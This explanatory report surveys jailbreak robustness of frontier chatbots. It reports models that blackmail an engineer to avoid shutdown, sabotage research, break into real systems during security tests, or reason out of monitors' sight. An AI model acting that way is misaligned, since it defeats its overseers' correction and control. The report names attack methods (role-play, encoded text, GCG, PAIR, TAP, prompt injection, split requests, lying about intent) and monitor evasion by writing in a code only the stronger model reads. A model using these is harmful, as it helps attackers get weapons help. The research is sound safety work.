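Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot has to get past the model's own training and any other defenses the developer has added, such as external classifiers and account bans. Security testers face much the same defenses, so their results show how hard real systems are to break. The results are less useful for explaining why one system is harder to break than another.

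### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

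However, some systems had become much harder to break. AISI timed expert attackers as they tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. The attackers needed 10 minutes for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

The two times measure different kinds of work, because a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak. Part of the increase may therefore reflect only that known attacks no longer worked. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas companies defend most heavily.

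AISI found that the same model could take far longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other purposes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other purposes. Safety training or classifiers aimed at biology can explain this gap, but model size can't, since both times are for the same model.

AISI also found little evidence that more capable models are better defended. Scores on GPQA, the science test, accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The data come from the Gray Swan agent competition with almost 2,000 participants, so this figure doesn't independently confirm that competition's results. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

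Greater model capability can help an attacker if the defenses don't improve too. For example, if a small model monitors a much more capable one, an attacker can write in a language or code that only the more capable model understands, and the monitor will miss the harmful content.

### Two models that held and two that broke

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading commercial models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker built another 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any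 one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower limit, because no attack succeeded. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They presumably also depend on what each company charges for queries, so the counts are a better guide to robustness.

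About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both kinds of attack worked best against the same models in the same areas, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

Universal jailbreaks could exist even though none turned up among 1,000 random attacks. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations of building blocks were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

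The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. Human reviewers checked a sample of responses and found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the judges missed a third of the successes for every attack, an attack that worked on all the biology requests would score only 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than a count of zero in cyber, where the judges missed 11.4%.

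Grok 4.5 was one of the models with no universal jailbreaks in biology, but in each of the other four areas it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. If the improvement in biology is real, it seems to come from protection added for that area, since a general benefit of capability should have appeared in the other areas too.

Reasoning settings don't explain the ranking either. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that broke, ran at their highest available settings throughout. Timm and colleagues first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium, and planned to retest at high only the attacks that passed the screening. The same setting may mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies. Timm and colleagues credit the success of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on several layers of defense.

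### A perfect score on direct requests

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is capable but has weak defenses. It refused every harmful request that FAR.AI sent without disguise. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) then tested three jailbreaks that required no machine learning expertise. One succeeded every time and the other two succeeded 99.6% of the time. No jailbreak's success rate fell below 98% in any area.

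The jailbreak that succeeded in every test took about 15 minutes of work. Someone had shared it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The other two jailbreaks took 45 and 150 minutes. Jailbreaking barely reduced the model's ability in biology, chemistry or coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

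Safety training had taught DeepSeek's model to refuse plainly harmful requests, but almost none of that resistance carried over to disguised ones. A test with only direct requests would have given the model a perfect score. FAR.AI ran the attacks through DeepSeek's official service, so any filters DeepSeek used there didn't stop them either.

The weakness is hard to fix because DeepSeek has published the weights. A company can update a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't change copies that other people have downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

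The security company F5 scores models on their resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and its rankings show a similar gap between capability and security. F5 ranked the open model GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 for capability but 24th for security. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 94.61 for security, slightly above the more capable Claude Fable 5.1 at 92.30. A difference of about two points may not mean much, but it doesn't suggest that the larger model is safer.

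### Low success rates and many attempts

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, current as of early December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in the tracker's tests of AI agents. Gray Swan also tests how well 54 models withstand jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. It collects attacks through public competitions and measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table shows three models released in November.

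| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates look low, but an attacker can keep trying. With the repeated-attempts formula, a 2.9% chance per attempt gives

$$1-(1-0.029)^{50}\approx 77\%$$

over 50 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. The true figure would be lower if some requests are much harder than others, and could be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure.

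On the same assumptions, a model would need an attack success rate of about 0.1% per attempt to keep the chance of a break below 5% over 50 attempts. None of the 24 models ranked in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition had a rate that low. The rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts is about 14%.

### Comparing versions from one developer

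OpenAI sells several versions of each generation of its models and adapts the safeguards to what each model can do. In the GPT-5.6 family, according to OpenAI, Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Because the versions differ in protection as well as capability, comparing them does not isolate the effect of size on jailbreak robustness.

Safeguards can differ greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. They also interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets users retry prompts on less capable models. Heavier safeguards could be the whole reason a flagship model resists attacks better than a cheaper one. This applies to both GPT-6.2 Astra's small lead over GPT-6.2 Sol in Gray Swan's tests and Yin and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.6 Terra resisted prompt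 injections much better than Luna.

Comparisons between generations provide better evidence about training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques for robustness, and says that its previous round of improvements concentrated on the classifiers around the model. It also reports that the gain holds over longer interactions.

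This is still weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Astra is more capable than Sol as well as differently trained, and OpenAI chose the attacks. But the result helps interpret FAR.AI's test, which found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in any area, including cyber. If the model itself failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, external classifiers may well have stopped many of FAR.AI's. This is only a plausible reading, because the two sets of attacks were different.

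Gains from training don't always last. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, but Mowshowitz writes that this only partly solved the problem. The rates in Gray Swan's table may also have come with more over-refusal.

Developers' documents contain very little information about how reasoning affects jailbreak robustness. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most use happens at that setting, but measures capabilities at the highest. FAR.AI mostly tested at high settings. OpenAI's and FAR.AI's results could therefore differ because of the reasoning settings, the attacks or the classifiers. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't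 allow a clear comparison of reasoning settings either.

### Which layer stopped the attack

A simple formula shows why a product's attack success rate says so little about its model. Let *m* be the share of attacks that the model would comply with, and *c* the share of those that external classifiers catch. The attack success rate for the whole product is then

$$m(1-c).$$

Suppose one model would comply with half of all attacks, but its classifiers catch 98% of those. A second model would comply with only 1% and has no classifiers. Both products have an attack success rate of 1%. If someone copied the weights and ran the models without classifiers, the rate would be 50% for the first and still 1% for the second.

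Comparisons between open and closed models are particularly affected. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. The testers reach closed models through the developers' own services but run open models locally without safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what an attacker faces, but it compares *m*(1 − *c*) for closed models with *m* for open ones. An open model could therefore score worse even if its training was just as good. Artificial Analysis also looks separately at refusals by the model and blocks by the service, which a single success rate combines.

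The effects of reasoning and classifiers are also hard to separate. Timm and colleagues say more reasoning generally makes a product harder to jailbreak because the model has more room to notice the attack and a separate monitor has more text in which to detect it. The extra text helps the monitor even if the model itself would have complied. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as fairly pessimistic about defenses until recently, and links his change of view partly to the rise of reasoning. His optimism could be justified for monitored products without applying to a model running alone.

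The tester's account may also affect the results. OpenAI makes its model refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Someone who sends thousands of attacks from one account could trigger this stricter behavior and measure more resistance than a new customer would encounter.

Developers could separate some of these effects by testing jailbreaks with safeguards set to observe without blocking. OpenAI used this setting in one test of whether GPT-6 Astra would cheat on very difficult hacking tasks. In a jailbreak test, the model's answers would give *m* and the classifiers' records would give *c* for the same attacks. Repeating the test at several reasoning settings would show which of the two changes as the model reasons for longer. Measuring the effect of size would still require models of different sizes with the same safety training, and companies have little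 commercial reason to build them.

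## Whether a model's own values can supply the robustness

External classifiers protect a product, but they don't protect a copy of the model that someone else runs without them. A model that refused harmful requests because of its own values would still refuse them when run this way, at least until someone retrained it. "Values" here means only stable dispositions to favor some outcomes over others.

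One hopeful argument is that models' own values will make them hard to jailbreak as they improve. It has three premises: larger models have more coherent preferences, training on principles generalizes further than training on attacks, and reasoning lets a model apply its principles to unfamiliar inputs. If all three are true, developers don't have to anticipate every way of disguising a harmful request, because the model's values would still give it a reason to refuse.

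### Coherent preferences

The main evidence on coherence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 chat models which of two events they would prefer. They then gave each event a utility, a number for how much the model favors it, and fitted

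$$\Pr[x\text{ over }y]=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the model picks *x* over *y*. Each event's utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the variance allows for inconsistent answers. Φ converts *z* into a probability. If *x*'s average utility is 1 higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

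One set of utilities can predict all of a model's choices only if those choices are consistent. As models became more capable, these predictions became more accurate and the models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, while the largest models had cycles in less than 1%.

These choices were also stable under ordinary changes to the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, relabeled the options, or placed the questions after long passages of software work. But the researchers did not search for changes that would alter the answers, as an attacker would.

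Another part of the study, designed to simulate politicians, comes closer to an attack. The researchers began each question by telling a Llama model that it was a particular politician. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. One opening sentence was therefore enough to produce very different preferences. The model may have played these roles without its own values changing. Still, role-play is a common jailbreak, and a harmful answer is just as useful to an attacker when the model writes it in character.

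An attack can also succeed by changing how a model understands its options, without changing how it ranks them. The publisher's chatbot might consistently prefer that readers not learn the novel's ending, yet still write the play because it sees the choice as between helping with a play and refusing to.

Coherence might help more against gradual attacks. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for increasingly strong hints about the ending. A chatbot with inconsistent preferences might give every hint, even though it would refuse to reveal the ending outright. One that consistently ranked outcomes by what the reader ends up knowing would stop at some point. This is plausible, but *Utility Engineering* didn't test it.

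It's also unclear how much these preferences affect behavior. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these questions still ask the model to state a choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they ranked highly in return for better work on realistic tasks, and concluded that coherent preferences aren't evidence that a model will act on them in other contexts.

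Even preferences that guide behavior may be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also showed that anyone with the weights can easily change a model's preferences. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions raised its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Coherent preferences alone therefore give little reason to expect a model to resist jailbreaks.

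### Teaching a model the rules

In much ordinary safety training, developers use written rules to decide which answers are good, but the model sees only the answers and has to infer the rules. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method that teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a model prompts that raised safety questions, together with the relevant part of OpenAI's specification, and collected the reasoning and answers. A scoring model, also given the specification, filtered out poor examples.

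Next, OpenAI deleted the specification from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so the model had to learn to recall the rules without seeing them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewarded answers that followed the specification. Nobody had to write or label the training answers by hand.

In a published example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the request, cites the rule against helping people break the law, and identifies the instruction as a trick, then refuses.

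OpenAI tested the method on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and harmless questions from XSTest. The o1 models were better at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test measured jailbreak resistance directly, but only against a fixed set of attacks. The o1 models also differed from the others in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't isolate the training's effect.

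Later work suggests that models don't always recall a rule, reason about it and then decide. Ri and colleagues found that whether a model will refuse can often be predicted before it starts reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior to the base model, meaning the model before safety training, and uses this attribution to improve safety at inference time.

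Reading a model's reasoning trace is also becoming a less reliable way to check whether it follows its rules. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

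### Training on character instead of harms

If good values generalize, training that never mentions harmful requests should still make a model harder to jailbreak. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Personality Alignment*. They used latent-space adversarial training to teach models to agree with 45 statements about personality traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness (for example, "I choose words with care") and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice and sycophancy.

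The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. TAP is a version of the rewriting attack that tries several approaches at once.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised request | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient attack (GCG) | 27% | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| Rewriting attack (PAIR) | 25% | 3% | 15% | 11% |
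| Branching rewriting attack (TAP) | 26% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

Llama 3 improved much more than Llama 2, which improved only slightly. Le and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. TAP succeeded against this version 38% of the time, more often than against the original model, so the content of the statements matters. But training a model to endorse malice could itself make it less robust, so a version trained on neutral statements would be a better comparison.

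It's also doubtful that the successful model had learned good judgment. It refused 97.3% of the requests in a test set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so much of its resistance may be caution toward anything that looks suspicious. This problem isn't specific to personality training, since a model trained with an earlier latent-space method refused 99.6%. The experiment covered only two small models, so it's unclear whether larger models gain more from this kind of training.

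### Explaining why

Anthropic has tested training on principles much more extensively, but against a different problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent harms someone to achieve a goal (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In one fictional test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

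The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in these tests. Some sets contained dilemmas much like those in the tests. The advice set was less similar because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
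| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice set worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, despite having about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it produced better results in a broader automated audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from the model. Without this revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

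In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These strong results for training on principles don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. Some of the reinforcement learning data contained jailbreak attempts, and the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when the researchers added tools and more varied instructions to this data. This shows that safety training on chat requests can help with dilemmas for agents, but the researchers didn't test whether training on those dilemmas makes a model safer on chat requests. Kutasov and colleagues say that training directly against a specific jailbreak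 is sensible, because they see such a jailbreak as a narrow problem.

The tests also differ from jailbreaks because nobody adjusted the dilemmas to defeat the trained model. They measure behavior in difficult but fixed situations, and a rate of 1% there could become much higher if someone searched for the most effective wording.

Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good behavior seems to have depended partly on playing the character of Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the improved training, answered differently when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed. If a model's values depend on the character it is playing, a role-play attack can try to move the model out of that character.

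### How far the training carries over

Other results on training with documents conflict. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before teaching them how to behave. Two models given the same later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

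OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described well-behaved or badly behaved AIs.

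Lindsey is also pessimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, because training on principles can generalize better than training on examples of good behavior and still generalize poorly. Lindsey's statement is about alignment training in general and isn't a measurement of jailbreaks either.

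Training aimed at specific failures may also generalize better than the hopeful argument assumes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents were free to choose their methods, which may have included teaching principles, so the study doesn't directly compare teaching principles with training against specific failures.

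### Four conditions for a safe answer

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data. There must be a specification that settles what is allowed. The model must know that specification and be able to apply it to the case at hand. The publisher's chatbot could fail on any of these.

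| Condition | How the chatbot could fail |
|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | It reads a review containing an instruction to reveal the ending, and obeys |
| Having a specification | The rule forbids revealing the ending but doesn't cover a list of characters who survive |
| Knowing the specification | Nobody has taught the chatbot the rule |
| Applying the specification | It doesn't recognize that the play would reveal the ending |

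Zaremba and colleagues say their experiments on longer reasoning test only a model's ability to apply a specification. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. More time can help a judge rule better, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law or reveal laws that nobody has published.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each of the conditions other than application holds in 95% of cases, independently of the others. All three then hold together in

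$$0.95^3\approx 86\%$$

of cases. Even if longer reasoning made the model apply its rules perfectly, it could guarantee a safe answer only in those cases. An attacker would also look for the remaining 14% on purpose, so the success rate could be much higher than 14%.

The conditions aren't always clearly separate. Longer reasoning helped o1 ignore instructions in a web page. It may have made o1 better at separating instructions from data, or o1 may already have been able to tell them apart and needed the time only to act on the difference. Extra reasoning helped much less when Yin and colleagues' attacker made an injected task look like part of the user's request.

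Supporters of value-based robustness can reply that a good judge also considers what a law is for. A chatbot that understood why the publisher wanted to protect the ending would refuse to list the surviving characters, even without a rule about them. Training on principles is meant to teach this ability, so it could help where the specification has gaps.

Giving a model more discretion also makes it easier to persuade, because a model that weighs reasons can find reasons to comply, including ones the attacker supplied. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of the problems behind recent incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Nobody had jailbroken the models, but the incidents show that a model can also use reasoning to justify a harmful action.

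### When the model is deceived

Good values may not help a model that has false information. A person can lie about who they are or why they are asking, and a well-meaning model may then help for good reasons. An attacker can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts and ask for them separately. This may be the most serious objection to relying on a model's values, because it applies even if the values are perfect.

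Suppose that answering a request brings a benefit *b* if the person is honest and causes harm *h* if the person is malicious, and that *p* is the probability of malice. Answering does more good than harm on average if

$$(1-p)\,b>p\,h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If the harm *h* is 999 times the benefit *b*, the model should answer only when *p* is below 0.1%. A model with good values weighs *b* and *h* properly. But its estimate of *p* depends on information about the person, and in a chat that person may supply most of it. A convincing story that lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.01% changes the right decision from refusing to answering.

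A model's answers can depend heavily on what users reveal about their intentions. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The model was withholding the right answers from users who announced bad intentions, so a malicious user could get them by not mentioning those intentions. Suppressing a single internal feature linked to refusal restored accuracy to 93%, so an attacker with the weights might not need to hide their intentions.

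One reply is that a model doesn't have to accept a user's claims as true. Lying in a chat is easy, so malicious people can claim to be doctors or researchers as easily as real doctors and researchers can. If both groups make the claim equally often, it shouldn't change *p*. A sensible model would choose the response that works best across everyone who might send the same message. When the possible harm is extreme, *b*/(*b* + *h*) is so small that no unverified story would justify an answer.

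This policy protects against lies, but it also means refusing some honest people, including professionals who need the information. Checking their identity would reduce these refusals, but the check would have to come from outside the model. The policy also does little against someone who asks for the information in harmless-looking parts, because *h* looks small for each part.

Reasoning can help a model recognize a harmful request that has been split into parts, if the parts appear together. In the long-document experiment, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely to scattered requests more often when it reasoned for longer. But if an attacker asks for each part in a new conversation, a model without memory of the other conversations can't connect them. A company can compare conversations from the same account, though an attacker can use several accounts or several companies' models. Defenders can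 reply that a dangerous project often includes at least one step that is both difficult and recognizably harmful, and that refusing to help with it may be enough. How often that is true depends on the kind of harm.

The security incidents give mixed support to another reply, that more capable models should become better at noticing lies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that models being tested were told they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it. Better detection would have required them to take that evidence seriously even though it conflicted with their task. A liar can also start a new conversation after every failure, and the model won't remember the earlier attempts.

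A deceived model arguably hasn't been jailbroken, since its answer may follow its specification. Zaremba and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe innocent-looking questions that get around the purpose of a rule. The distinction matters for judging the model, but the person who deceived it still gets the harmful information. A model could therefore become impossible to jailbreak in the strict sense and still be open to misuse.

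### Could models become impossible to jailbreak?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes something close to this. In July 2027, the scenario's fictional company releases a model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. The model is extremely robust to jailbreaks, so it is of little use to terrorists while it runs on the company's servers, but its weights would still be very dangerous if stolen.

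Recent tests give this forecast some support. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though defenses other than the models' values may have stopped the attacks. In the scenario, the model stays on company servers, so external classifiers could also help stop attacks there.

The evidence against complete robustness is stronger. In November 2026, every model in Gray Swan's competition still failed on some attempts, and a persistent attacker would have a realistic chance of jailbreaking even the best one. Newer models can also be less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were.

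Testing can't establish that a model is impossible to jailbreak either. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds would therefore take about three million failures in a row. Even that would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a new kind of attack could work much more often.

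Extreme robustness also wouldn't prove that a model has good values. Later in *AI 2027*, the same company builds a more capable model with goals its developers never intended. Training can make a model reliably refuse every attacker and still leave its other dispositions unsafe.
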